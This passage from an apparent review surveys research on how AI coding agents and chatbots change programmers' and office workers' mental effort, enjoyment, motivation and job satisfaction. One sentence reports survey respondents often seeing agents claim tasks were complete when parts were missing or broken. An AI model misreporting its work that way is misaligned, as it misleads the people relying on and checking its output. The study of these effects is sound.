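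Programmers find it harder to skim an agent's work when they are responsible for it. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), one person said AI had not eased their mental load because they were accountable for the result and had to check it line by line. They also felt they ought to do more because AI made it possible.

Programmers who switch between sessions also have to remember what each agent is doing, what it has already tried and which decisions are still open. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues could not remember what they had asked for in one window after concentrating on another. Others found that an agent had been waiting for an answer without their noticing. Running several agents also fills the pauses that programmers used to have while the computer worked. One developer with five or six agents was almost always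 answering their questions or redirecting them, and compared this to coding full-time again.

Better tools can reduce some of this effort. Long and colleagues built a program that helps developers divide up tasks, records what each agent has done and shows which one needs attention. Sixteen developers tried short coding tasks with and without it. With the program, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate, and they reported that they needed less effort to keep track of agents and switched between them less. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents, and they still had to work out what was wrong when an agent needed help.

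Uncertainty about whether the work is finished can also be tiring. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents often saw agents report that a task was complete when parts were missing or broken. Programmers who write a feature themselves usually know which parts they haven't done yet. A reviewer has to look for missing parts without knowing whether there are any, and it is hard to decide when to stop.

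People may also underestimate the effort of working with AI. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 computer science students read three short programs with access to the chatbot Gemini and three without it. A small motor on each student's arm or shoulder vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. People react more slowly when another task takes up more of their attention. Reactions were 11.2% slower with the chatbot, even after the researchers excluded periods of typing, but the students did not rate the workload as higher.

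The students were still about 7% slower during the quiz that followed, when they no longer had the chatbot. They scored well whether or not they had used it, so there was no sign that the extra effort had improved their understanding.

The students were novices using a chatbot, so the size of the effect may be quite different for experienced developers supervising agents. Those developers notice some of the strain, since most of Wu and colleagues' respondents rated at least half of the supervision activities as highly demanding. But if they overlook part of the effort, as the students did, some of the 83% who said agents reduced their workload may be saving less effort than they think.

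## Whether programmers enjoy the work more or less

Most programmers who keep using AI assistants say they like working with them, but some have lost the part of the job they enjoyed most. Among the agent users Wu and colleagues surveyed, 72% said coding had become more enjoyable, and the AI enthusiasts surveyed in 2025 gave an average rating of 5.11 out of 6. Neither survey followed people over time or included those who had stopped using the tools. Research that tracked individual programmers for six months found that a growing minority were unhappy, mainly because the tools broke their concentration. Interviews and personal accounts suggest that programmers' reactions depend largely on what they liked about programming.

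### Following 95 engineers for six months

For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Annie Vella and Kelly Blincoe of the University of Auckland surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first survey had 158 eligible respondents, the second had 101, and 95 people answered both. All respondents used AI assistants, and more than half did so daily. ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot were the most common tools, each used by 70% of respondents in October and 58% in April. Use of Cursor, which includes an agent, rose from 16% to 29%. The results therefore mostly concern chat and code completion, at a time when some engineers were starting to use agents.

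The engineers rated how AI had changed the time they spent on six tasks, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more). By April, 82% said they spent less time writing code, and 2% said they spent more. Vella and Blincoe also averaged the ratings for creation tasks (designing, writing and refactoring code) and for verification tasks (reviewing, testing and debugging). Among the 88 people they could compare, the verification average exceeded the creation average by 0.26 at first and by 0.53 later, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance.

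This doesn't mean that engineers spent more hours on verification. The verification average in April was 2.92, just below the midpoint of 3, so on average they thought AI saved them a little time on checking too. It saved them more on creating. Suppose an engineer used to spend 20 hours a week creating and 10 checking, and AI cuts these to 12 and 9. Checking now takes up 43% of that time instead of a third, although it takes an hour less. (These numbers are invented.)

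The ratings may also miss some of the checking. Vella and Blincoe suggest that engineers didn't count reading and correcting the AI's suggestions as "reviewing" or "testing" because they did it while writing code. They propose a separate category, supervisory engineering work, for directing the AI and evaluating and correcting its output.

The survey had no question about enjoyment. The closest were three about how AI affected people's experience of development, covering flow (working "seamlessly" and concentrating without interruptions), cognitive load (the mental effort needed to complete tasks) and feedback loops (how quickly and effectively people get feedback and act on it). The table shows average ratings among the 94 people who answered these questions both times, where 1 means AI made things much worse, 3 means no change and 5 means much better.

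| Effect of AI on | October 2024 | April 2025 | Gave a higher rating in April | Gave a lower rating in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loops | 3.73 | 3.95 | 33% | 18% |
| Cognitive load | 3.74 | 3.60 | 19% | 29% |
| Flow | 3.54 | 3.36 | 27% | 35% |

Views of productivity hardly changed. In both surveys, 84% of respondents said AI had made them more productive.

### Is there a productivity-experience paradox?

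Vella and Blincoe call this pattern a "productivity-experience paradox" because engineers kept reporting higher productivity while their experience of the work got worse. Earlier research had found that developers feel more productive when they can concentrate without interruption. In October, engineers who said AI helped their flow tended to report larger productivity gains, with a correlation of 0.49. By April, the correlation had fallen to 0.20.

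The averages only weakly support the claim that experience got worse. Ratings for flow and cognitive load fell, but by too little to distinguish from chance in a group of this size. Both averages also stayed above 3, so engineers still thought, on average, that AI helped them concentrate and reduced their mental effort. Of the three changes, only the improvement in feedback loops was statistically significant.

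There is better evidence that things got worse for a minority. The share who said AI had worsened at least one of the three aspects rose from 14% in October (about 13 people) to 27% in April (about 25). Within this group, the share who said AI disrupted their flow rose from 54% (about 7 people) to 76% (about 19). The number who complained only about the other two aspects stayed at about six, so almost all of the increase came from people whose flow was disrupted. One engineer reported "less 'in the zone' time" because they switched context more often while the AI produced code.

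Vella and Blincoe don't report a significance test for this increase. It would be significant at the 5% level under a standard test for paired answers if no more than nine of the original 13 had left the unhappy group by April. That is plausible, since none of them later rated all three aspects positively. But the result also depends on the researchers' cutoff for the unhappy group, which included people whose rating fell from 3 to 2 but not those whose rating fell from 5 to 3.

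The evidence that productivity and experience have become disconnected is weaker. Changes in engineers' experience did not correlate with changes in their productivity ratings, but 77% gave the same productivity rating both times. With so little change in those ratings, the survey could easily have missed a real connection.

People can also feel more productive and more strained for different reasons. In a study of professional developers using Copilot in their normal working environment, mental load during heavy development work came from interacting with the AI, while the feeling of productivity depended on the quality of its output. A better model could therefore make developers feel more productive without making it less tiring to write prompts and check answers.

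Those developers were generally satisfied with AI, particularly for monotonous, repetitive and structured tasks. Code suggestions and chat each reduced their perceived workload, but the reduction was smaller when they used both in the same task. This may be relevant to the engineers in New Zealand and elsewhere, who went from using an average of 1.9 tools to 2.9 in six months.

Long before AI assistants, Lisanne Bainbridge described work reduced to monitoring automated systems as "very boring but very responsible". Vella and Blincoe quote her but argue that supervising a coding assistant is more active, because the engineer keeps deciding what to delegate and judging what comes back. This probably makes it less boring, but the frequent decisions also make it harder to stay absorbed in the work.

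### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Survey respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. The company also analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August, and found that the share of sessions spent on new features rose from 14% to 37% and the share on design or planning from 1% to 10%. Staff were therefore using Claude Code more for work that programmers in other surveys enjoyed or wanted to keep.

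On average, staff said they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. They also said they would not have done 27% of it without Claude. This extra work included dashboards, exploratory experiments and small repairs.

These two figures suggest that between 29% and 56% of the assisted work replaced tasks that programmers would have done by hand and might have enjoyed. The share is 56% if they would have disliked all of the work in the 27%, and 29% if they would have disliked none of it. But the figures don't show how people felt about doing the work with Claude. Someone who dislikes writing documentation might also dislike checking it, and someone who likes building features might enjoy directing an agent to build them.

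In the interviews, staff disagreed sharply about whether they missed coding by hand. One person who had programmed for 25 years said it was "the end of an era for me" and that feeling competent at programming was central to their job satisfaction. Another said that "spending your day prompting Claude is not very fun or fulfilling". A third missed getting absorbed in refactoring but would gladly give that up to get much more done. One engineer had expected to feel scared or bored by this point but was excited instead, having realised that "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code".

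People disagreed about the social side of the work too. Questions that used to go to colleagues now went to Claude first. Some liked not having to interrupt anyone, while others were sad to need their colleagues less. One person enjoyed going back and forth with Claude because they could be pickier than with a human. About half said they worked with their team much as before.

Anthropic lists several reasons for caution:

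- The participants worked for the company that makes Claude, had early access to its tools and had fairly secure jobs.
- About half responded to posts in internal chat channels, and the rest were among 207 people whom the researchers contacted directly. The interviewees were the first 53 to respond. People with strong views may have been more likely to take part.
- The answers were not anonymous. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, begins by asking for the respondent's name.
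- Staff had to remember how much they had used AI a year earlier.
- The best models available at the time were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and agents have become much more capable since.

Employees who give their names have a reason to praise their employer's product, so their complaints are more convincing than their praise. However, 53 interviews at one company can't show how common such complaints are elsewhere.

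### Making things, mastering them and getting results

Anthropic suggests that people's reactions depend on which parts of software engineering they find most meaningful. Programmers who mainly enjoy making things by hand have the most enjoyment to lose. If the online shop's programmer likes working out how to turn an order into a row of the spreadsheet, an agent now does that part, and the programmer is left with writing instructions and checking the results.

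*The nature of my job has completely changed* (Smith, 2026) is a personal account of this loss. Smith can now produce working, tested code far faster than before, but dislikes working this way and describes being "stuck in grieving what I've lost". Writing code has been an almost lifelong interest, but Smith now spends the day writing requirements, answering the agent's questions, reading code and testing the results. Smith finds no flow in this work, and four hours of it feel like six.

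Other programmers enjoy mastering something difficult. Millspaugh's essay *The nature of the job* (February 2025, updated until September 2026) gives the example of a test that had to find a confirmation link in an email. A language model could easily write the code, so writing it by hand made no sense. But Millspaugh likes working out which built-in functions to combine and choosing between a more readable solution and a more elegant one.

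Millspaugh calls programming before AI "type 2 fun", meaning it was hard at the time but satisfying afterwards. Surveys can easily miss this kind of satisfaction. A programmer who spends three hours hunting for a bug might rate each hour as unpleasant and still count the search as the best part of the week. If an agent finds the bug in five minutes, the hourly ratings may improve even though the programmer has lost something they valued.

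AI can also give people a feeling of mastery. Some Anthropic engineers took on work outside their specialism, including one who normally worked on servers but used Claude to build a complex user interface. Vella and Blincoe heard from engineers who felt more confident about trying unfamiliar tools, but another complained of getting a working solution without understanding how or why it worked. AI may therefore make people happier if they enjoy being able to do more things, but less happy if they enjoy knowing exactly how things work. Some engineers also feared losing skills they already had.

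People who care most about results have the most to gain. *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever* (Russo, 16 August 2026) is a personal account by one such person, who leads engineers at the video company HeyGen and has not written code by hand for at least a year. Russo usually has five to ten AI sessions open, ships more code than ever, and no longer procrastinates on coding or documents, because starting a conversation with an agent is easy. The account is mainly about getting things done and has little about whether the work is fun. Russo also spends time on strategy and technical design, so handing work to an agent leaves Russo with more interesting work than it would leave someone who mostly implements other people's designs.

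The earlier invented example shows how the same agent can suit one programmer and not another. The agent raised the number of features finished in a day from one to two but cut a day's enjoyment of the tasks from 20 points to 10. If a programmer also gets 15 points of satisfaction from each finished feature, a day with the agent is worth 40 points and a day by hand is worth 35. For a programmer who gets only 2 points from each finished feature, the day with the agent is worth 14 points and the day by hand is worth 22.

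The personal accounts can't show how many programmers feel each way. Millspaugh links to more than a dozen similar essays, but people who feel they have lost something probably have more reason to write about it than people who are content.

People's values might explain their reactions, but they might also change along with them. The Anthropic engineer who cared about results had previously believed they enjoyed writing code. They may have discovered what they really liked, or adapted to a job that had already changed. Existing surveys don't settle this. In the survey by Sergeyuk and colleagues, 86% of programmers enjoyed building new features, but that could mean they liked writing the code or liked having the feature. Researchers could test whether values explain reactions by asking programmers what they value before they start using agents, then measuring their enjoyment several months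 later.

### Satisfaction with the job

Stack Overflow (2026) reports that the share of developers who were not happy at work rose from 28.4% in 2025 to 32.6% in 2026. Attitudes to AI tools improved slightly over the same period, after a sharp fall the year before.

| Stack Overflow's respondents | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy at work | 20% | 24.5% | 22.2% |
| Favourable view of AI tools | 72.0% | 59.7% | 62.0% |
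| Unfavourable view of AI tools | 6.4% | 20.4% | 21.5% |

Happiness at work and favourable views of AI moved in opposite directions in both years, which suggests that something else has more influence on job satisfaction. It doesn't show that liking AI makes people unhappy, because different people answer each year and fewer than half of the 30,903 respondents in 2026 answered the question about AI. Stack Overflow thought the improvement in job satisfaction in 2025 was probably related to higher pay in some roles. According to its guidance for leaders, developers' main needs at work that year were autonomy and trust to manage their own tasks, followed by meaningful problem-solving and competitive pay.

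For *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, Segal and Rachitsky (2026) surveyed technology workers in all kinds of roles about how working with AI had changed the way they saw themselves as professionals. Of those surveyed, 49% felt "amplified", meaning able to do more and do it better, 27% felt "redefined", 14% "destabilized" and 5% "diminished". People who felt amplified were much more optimistic about their careers than those who felt diminished.

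That gap comes partly from the questions themselves, because people who feel capable and valued are likely to be optimistic, whatever makes them feel that way. Dividing people into winners and losers also hides mixed feelings. When asked about their emotions towards AI, 77% chose at least one positive and one negative.

In the same survey, the share of respondents with significant burnout rose from 44.7% to 55.7% in a year, even though 82% in 2026 said AI was making them measurably more productive. The survey covered designers, researchers and founders as well as programmers. The quality of people's managers was the strongest driver of burnout, so the increase can't be attributed to AI alone.

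### Why the results differ

Leaving out people who stopped using the tools can greatly raise the share who report more enjoyment. Suppose 100 programmers try an agent and 20 of them stop using it. If 72% of the remaining 80 enjoy coding more, but only two of the 20 who stopped do, the share among everyone who tried it is about 60%. (Apart from the 72%, these numbers are invented.) Vella and Blincoe warn that their 84% applies only to continuing users. They also lost 40% of their first group before the second survey, and people disillusioned with AI may have been less willing to take another survey about it.

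This bias may be shrinking as AI becomes harder to avoid. A programmer who disliked Copilot in 2023 could switch it off and drop out of surveys of users. In 2026, Smith feels unable to return to coding by hand because colleagues with AI work so much faster, so Smith would still count as a user. If more programmers keep using AI because they feel they have to, average enjoyment among users could fall even if nobody's feelings had changed.

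Novelty can make early results look better. Microsoft's "Dear Diary" trial, run before agents were common, randomly gave some developers access to an AI assistant and compared their beliefs before and after three weeks. Vella and Blincoe cite it among research that reported greater enjoyment but also concerns such as reduced autonomy and doubts about the code's correctness. The trial's researchers recommended following people for six months to a year. Vella and Blincoe followed people for six months, but many participants had probably used AI before the study began, so their study can't show how people's feelings changed after their first few weeks of using AI.

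Pressure to deliver faster can remove the benefit of a tool that people otherwise like. In Segal and Rachitsky's survey, 51% worried about having to do more for the same pay, and 46% about getting trapped in an unsustainable pace. Smith's teammates can produce far more with AI than Smith can by hand, so the team's expectations have risen. Someone in that position may blame the agent when the pace is what makes the day unpleasant, or may dislike the job despite enjoying the agent.

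Developers may also notice less of a benefit once the faster pace becomes normal. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in a survey by Atlassian, which sells project management software, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Only 28% reported noticeably less friction than before AI. The tools grew more capable over that period, so the drop probably has another cause. Developers may now be comparing their work with last year's AI-assisted week, new tasks and corrections may be filling the saved hours, or the survey may have reached different people.

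Some programmers fear for their jobs, and this can affect how they answer questions about AI. One employee told Anthropic that their daily work seemed to be making their job unnecessary. Among technology workers of all kinds, however, only 22% told Segal and Rachitsky that they worried about losing their job to AI. More feared overwork than that, and about four in ten worried about losing their job for any reason.

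The type of tool also matters, but the evidence doesn't show that agents are less enjoyable than completion. Complaints about broken concentration were already increasing among the engineers Vella and Blincoe studied, most of whom used chat and completion. By April, 82% of the engineers were using a different combination of tools, so a new tool may have caused some of the complaints. In 2026, most of Wu and colleagues' respondents enjoyed coding more with agents.

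Agents and code completion may also interrupt people in different ways. A programmer could find an agent's long pauses less disruptive than completion's frequent suggestions, or could lose track of the problem while waiting. To compare them fairly, researchers would need the same programmers to do similar tasks by hand, with completion and with an agent, and rate their enjoyment during and after the work.

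## Motivation and satisfaction in other knowledge work

Writers, product developers and office staff have also reported good experiences with AI, but they seem to like it less when all they do is approve its work. The evidence is thinner than it is for programmers. Most of it comes from one-time surveys or experiments that lasted a day or two at most, and it mainly concerns chatbots, not agents.

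### Going back to work without AI

Yukun Liu, Suqing Wu and colleagues ran four experiments with more than 3,500 participants, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) lists tasks such as writing an email or a Facebook post and reviewing an employee's performance. Some participants did their first task with ChatGPT and then a different task on their own, while others did both tasks on their own.

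In a study that the researchers described in a *Harvard Business Review* article (reprinted in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*), performance reviews written with AI were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone, and emails were warmer. But when people moved from the AI-assisted task to the unaided one, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% on average and their boredom rose by 20%. Both stayed fairly steady among people who worked without AI throughout.

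People became bored on a task they did without AI, although the headline of Braun's article in Fortune says that AI "makes employees bored with their jobs". Motivation could have fallen because AI had made the first task more interesting than usual, or because using AI made the next task less interesting than usual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people normally rate their interest in such tasks at 4.5 out of 7. If AI raises interest in the first task to 5.06 and interest returns to 4.5 on the second, motivation falls by 11%. It also falls by 11% if interest stays at 4.5 on the first task and drops to 4 on the second.

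Liu and colleagues favour an explanation closer to the second, arguing that AI removes the most demanding parts of a task, which are often what makes it stimulating. People also felt less in control while working with AI. Returning to solo work restored their sense of control but not their interest. The researchers warn that this could lead to disengagement and burnout over time, but they studied only two consecutive tasks, which is too short a period to test for long-term effects.

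If the effect lasts in real jobs, people would feel it most in the work they still do without AI. That would fit METR's second trial, where some developers held back tasks they might have had to do without AI, though they may have done so to save time. The researchers suggest starting the day with demanding solo work and leaving AI-assisted work for later. This would avoid the switch that caused the drop, but the experiments did not test the suggestion.

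### When people only approve

How people feel during AI-assisted work depends partly on which part of it they keep. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, asked 285 students to write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on a second day. They randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working with it:

- In the confirmation group, ChatGPT produced the idea, outline, draft and edits. Students could accept or reject its work but could not add ideas.
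- In the human creativity group, students came up with the idea and outline. ChatGPT then wrote and edited the story, and students approved the result.
- In the copilot group, students and ChatGPT worked together from the first idea to the last edit.

The three groups took about the same time. Students who could only approve rated the AI's help and the experience of working with it lower, even though they credited it with more of the story. In essays written afterwards they expressed less pride, and one felt "super removed from the content of the story". The change in their stories' quality ratings between the two days was also 0.43 points worse than the copilot group's, on a seven-point scale.

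Some of the results on satisfaction are less certain. Students in the confirmation group rated the flexibility of the writing process at 5.10 out of 7 without AI and 4.31 with it, but this drop was not statistically distinguishable from the changes in the other groups. Few jobs forbid people to contribute ideas, so the effects in an office are probably smaller than those in the experiment. Hosanagar and Ahn expect better models to change the results on speed and quality more than those on satisfaction, because they think people will still want some control over creative work.

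The human creativity and copilot groups expressed similar pride and a similar sense of partnership with the AI. People may therefore not need to take part in every step to feel this way, as long as they make some of the important choices. A programmer who designs the online shop's spreadsheet feature and lets an agent write it is much like someone in the human creativity group, while one who approves an agent's plan and then its code is closer to the confirmation group. This difference could explain some of the disagreement among programmers, although students writing stories for course credit are weak evidence of how programmers feel.

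People may also lose interest simply because they believe an AI has done the creative part. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment by Nikolova and colleagues (2026) with representative samples of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. All participants rated the same three slogans encouraging people to drink more water, but the researchers told half the participants that a marketing professional had written the slogans and the other half that AI software had.

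People who thought the slogans came from AI found the task slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations. They were also 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer a slogan of their own, which about 26% of all participants did. They rated the slogans as less creative and less persuasive, so a belief that the AI had done too well to need their help doesn't explain why fewer of them contributed. The result fits Gans's idea that work means less to people when their own contribution makes less difference, but participants spent only a few minutes judging slogans and never worked with an AI.

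AI can also change how much effort seems worthwhile. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which AI sped up professional illustrators' early progress but sharply reduced the gains from continued effort. As an invented example, suppose an illustration scores 40 out of 100 after one hour by hand and 90 after four, but 75 and 85 with AI. The last three hours add 50 points by hand but only 10 with AI, so the illustrator has much less reason to continue. Many of the professionals stopped early, accepting lower final quality to save time. This may be sensible, but it removes the part of the work in which an illustrator might take most pride.

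### A day of product development at Procter & Gamble

The most favourable results come from an experiment in which experienced professionals worked on problems from their own jobs. Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran it at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024 and describe it in *The Cybernetic Teammate*. They analysed results for 791 employees who took part in a one-day online workshop to develop new product ideas. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs of one commercial and one research specialist. About half of the individuals and half of the pairs could use a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4.

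Participants rated their emotions before and after the task. The positive emotions were enthusiasm, energy and excitement, and the negative ones were anxiety, frustration and distress. The table shows the changes in these ratings, in standard deviations, relative to people who worked alone without AI.

| | Positive emotions | Negative emotions | Quality of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs without AI | +0.27 | +0.14 (not significant) | +0.25 |
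| Individuals with AI | +0.46 | −0.23 | +0.37 |
| Pairs with AI | +0.64 | −0.24 | +0.39 |

People working alone with AI felt at least as positive as pairs without it, and their solutions were about as good. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI can replace some of the emotional benefits of working with a colleague. Pairs with AI had the largest rise in positive emotions, so a colleague still helped even when people had AI. The fall in these pairs' negative emotions is less certain, because it was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' experience, seniority and other characteristics.

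Many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final solutions. They may have felt involved, rather than detached as the story-writing experiment might lead us to expect, because they chose what to ask, had years of experience with the products, and could see their best proposals go to senior managers. Their excitement did not make them overconfident, as they were 9.2 percentage points less likely than people working alone without AI to expect their solution to rank in the top tenth.

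AI may have weakened participants' judgement of ideas. Each person or pair produced five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while those with AI did so about 37% of the time. The AI's ideas were better on average, so the idea chosen with AI was usually still better than one chosen without it.

The findings about emotions may not apply to an ordinary week. Employees had enrolled in a company programme to learn about AI, and those who received the tool also had an hour of training in how to use it. Some of their excitement may have come from trying something new, or from getting what they had signed up for. The researchers asked about emotions on only one day. These results don't contradict the drop in intrinsic motivation that Liu and colleagues found when people went back to unaided work, because excitement after a workshop is different from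 intrinsic motivation, and no one at the workshop had to do a second task without the tool.

### What Korean workers did with the time they saved

Surveys can cover ordinary jobs over a longer period, but they rely on people's own estimates. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports a survey of 5,512 workers in South Korea, conducted in May and June 2025 and weighted to represent the country's workforce. About 52% had used generative AI for work, and 37% had done so in the previous week.

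These recent users estimated that AI had cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, but about half reported little or no change. People who saved more time did not produce more (the correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the gain as leisure on the job (breaks and other idle time), which rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of users' time.

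The sizes of these effects are not very consistent with each other. In a 40-hour week, 1.3 percentage points is about half an hour, whereas a 3.8% saving would be about an hour and a half for someone who worked all of it. The largest average saving the researchers report for any broad occupational group is about 2.8%, which is lower than the average for all users. The survey is therefore stronger evidence for the general point that saved time need not become extra output than for any exact figure for leisure.

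Suh and Oh also asked users how AI had changed their job satisfaction, on a scale from −5 to 5. Among people with similar characteristics, each 10% of working time saved was associated with a rise of 0.39 points, and each 10% increase in output with a rise of only 0.07. The average time saving of 3.8% would therefore correspond to a small rise of about 0.15 points. Users in their twenties reported larger gains than those in their fifties, and people who do physical work also reported larger gains. Workers' general motivation, income and education were not clearly related to the change in satisfaction.

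A worker who already likes AI may overestimate both the time it saves and the satisfaction it brings, so the survey doesn't prove that saving time caused the improvement. Still, the result makes sense in jobs with fixed targets, where a clerk who finishes the day's forms early can rest. Programmers don't get that rest if their team expects more features when they finish early.

AI might also improve a job by removing the duller tasks, even if it saves no time overall. To test this, Suh and Oh asked workers to rate whether each task gave them a sense of achievement. The share of time spent on tasks that gave workers this sense rose in some occupations and fell in others. Relatively few workers clearly gained both time and a better mix of tasks. About 70% of a typical user's time saving came from a single task, so AI's effect on how satisfying the job is depends a lot on whether the person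 liked that task.

### Longer days and harder hours

Other research has found that the time saved doesn't become free time for workers. Jiang and colleagues' time diaries showed longer hours in occupations more exposed to AI, and the Berkeley researchers found employees working through breaks. Both results can be consistent with the Korean survey. Most of the diaries date from before generative AI was common. The Korean workers estimated how much time AI had saved on particular tasks, and those savings may not shorten the workday if new tasks arrive.

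AI may also make each hour of work harder without lengthening the day. *AI in the Workplace* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026) cites research by Waardenburg at an organisation that automated its simple customer service tasks. The remaining work involved more emotional support, which employees found more meaningful. But they had lost the easy tasks that gave them a break, and they found the remaining work psychologically heavy.

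Suppose, using invented numbers, that an adviser spends three hours a day on 36 simple calls of five minutes each and five hours on 20 difficult calls of 15 minutes each. If an AI takes all the simple calls and difficult ones fill the gap, the adviser handles 32 difficult calls in the same eight hours. Each call may be worth more to the customer, and the adviser may feel more useful but also more tired at the end of the day.

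This resembles the complaint of programmers who run several agents and no longer get a pause while the computer works. The best measurement of mental fatigue so far also comes from programming. In White and colleagues' study, students using a chatbot showed signs of extra mental effort but did not report a higher workload. If office workers also overlook some of the strain, researchers who survey them about whether AI has made their work easier will miss it.

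Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 24 people in information technology, restaurants and bars, and healthcare between January and April 2024. Staff in technology and healthcare expected AI to improve their hours but worried that others would think AI did most of their work. Many interviewees had little or no experience using AI at work and were imagining a future with it, so their answers are better evidence of hopes and fears than of how AI affects job satisfaction.

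### AI and wellbeing in representative surveys

If AI had made a large share of workers much happier or unhappier, national surveys should show it. In *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, Giuntella, Konig and Stella (2025) used a German survey that interviews the same people repeatedly to compare workers in occupations where AI could do more of the work with those in less exposed occupations. The two groups' wellbeing had followed similar trends before AI became widely available. The researchers found no sizeable harm to the exposed group's wellbeing or mental health after that point, and some improvement in health, perhaps because jobs had become less physically demanding.

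The data end in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so they can't show how people feel about delegating their writing or analysis. Someone in an exposed occupation may also never have used AI. *AI and workers' wellbeing*, a summary for economists (Giuntella, Stella and König, 2025), indicates that the results were less reassuring when the researchers used workers' own reports of using AI.

More recent surveys cover the chatbot period but question each person only once. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* (Bather, Cuevas and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 6,238 employed Americans surveyed in March 2026. From a list of 11 kinds of task, such as writing, data analysis and customer support, respondents ticked those they had used AI for at work. Using AI for about three more kinds of task was associated with life satisfaction 0.11 standard deviations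 higher, after adjusting for income, occupation, education and other differences. AI use had no clear connection with psychological distress.

The same increase in use was associated with a 13% higher prevalence of loneliness. The association appears only after adjusting for income and similar differences, because AI users tend to earn more and people with high incomes are less often lonely. Bather and colleagues suggest that people who ask an AI for information have fewer casual exchanges with colleagues. Some of Anthropic's staff gave the same reason for missing their colleagues. The association could also arise because lonely people turn to AI more.

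In Europe, the connection with life satisfaction is reversed. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* (2026) finds that, among more than 8,000 surveyed employees in the European Union, those more exposed to AI at work were slightly less satisfied with life and felt slightly less secure financially. The results may differ because the American survey asked about tasks that people had used AI to do, while the European measure included software that allocates work to employees and automatically tracks them, which few people would choose for themselves. Both differences are small, and life satisfaction depends on much besides work.

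The jobs most exposed to AI have changed as well. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, compared 417 occupations using estimates of automation from 2013 and 2023. In the 2013 estimates, the jobs easiest to automate were the less satisfying ones. In the 2023 estimates, which account for language models, this pattern weakens or even reverses. Like Ranjit and colleagues' result for individual tasks, this finding describes only what AI could do. It is still a reason to be careful with older research, in which automation mostly meant losing work that people disliked.

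Universities and public institutions produced most of these studies. Suh and Oh work for the Bank of Korea, and Procter & Gamble helped to design the experiment on its own employees. Surveys by commercial firms often get more attention and tend to cover different questions. For example, in its introduction to the German researchers' summary, the website Naked Capitalism cites a survey by the payroll company ADP in which over 30% of American employees feared losing their livelihood to AI. That fear is a reason to be unhappy with a job, but it doesn't show whether people enjoy using AI.

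In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disavowed a paper on AI and scientists' work, saying it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an MIT doctoral student, had reported in late 2024 that an AI tool greatly increased discoveries at a materials laboratory, and that 82% of the scientists became less satisfied with their work. Journalists and researchers quoted the 82% figure widely because it seemed to show that AI takes the creative part of a job and leaves the drudgery. The figure is not evidence for or against that claim, and an article that relies on it needs other support.

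### Why the settings give different answers

The main studies differ in what people did with AI and in how long the researchers followed them.

| Study | What the AI did | Who decided to use it | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Association for Physician Leadership (Liu and colleagues) | Helped write and brainstorm | Researchers | Two tasks | Lower motivation on the next, unaided task |
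| Hosanagar and Ahn | Wrote stories, with or without students' ideas | Researchers | One session with AI | Lower satisfaction with AI among students who only approved |
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | Helped develop product ideas | Researchers, among employees who had enrolled to learn about AI | One day | More enthusiasm, less frustration |
| Suh and Oh | Whatever tasks workers used it for | Workers or their employers | Change recalled since starting to use AI | Slightly higher satisfaction among those who saved more time |

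Which part of a task AI takes over probably explains some of the variation, but it can't explain all of it, because the professionals at Procter & Gamble were enthusiastic even when they kept most of the AI's text. Experts may keep a sense of ownership by steering the AI and judging its suggestions. How much people mind handing over part of their work may also depend on their occupation. In Shao and colleagues' survey, workers in arts, design and media were much less willing than others to hand over tasks, so an illustrator may mind losing the drawing more than an analyst minds losing the first draft of a report.

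Experiments that assign people to use AI include those who would normally refuse, unlike surveys of users. In the Korean survey, people with stronger intrinsic motivation were also more likely to use AI in the first place, so comparing users with non-users might make AI appear to increase motivation even if it had no effect. Where managers require AI, the average user's experience could be worse than any of these surveys suggests.

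The results could change in either direction over time. Enthusiasm after one workshop may fade, and so may the boredom of returning to unaided work. People may also find better ways to divide tasks with AI, which the students in the confirmation group were not allowed to do. The trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot lasted long enough to reveal such changes, but its logs recorded emails and meetings and did not measure how workers felt. A similar trial could ask workers each month how much they enjoyed particular tasks, with and without AI, and whether they had chosen to use it.

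## Whether delegating to an AI feels like delegating to junior staff

Someone who hands a task to a coding agent has to explain it, check the result and answer for it, much as a manager does with a junior colleague. Some of Anthropic's staff describe themselves as managers of agents. The comparison is fairly useful as advice on how to supervise, but it describes the experience less well, because an agent doesn't develop as a person does and can't answer for its mistakes. Researchers have rarely asked people who delegate to both how the two compare.

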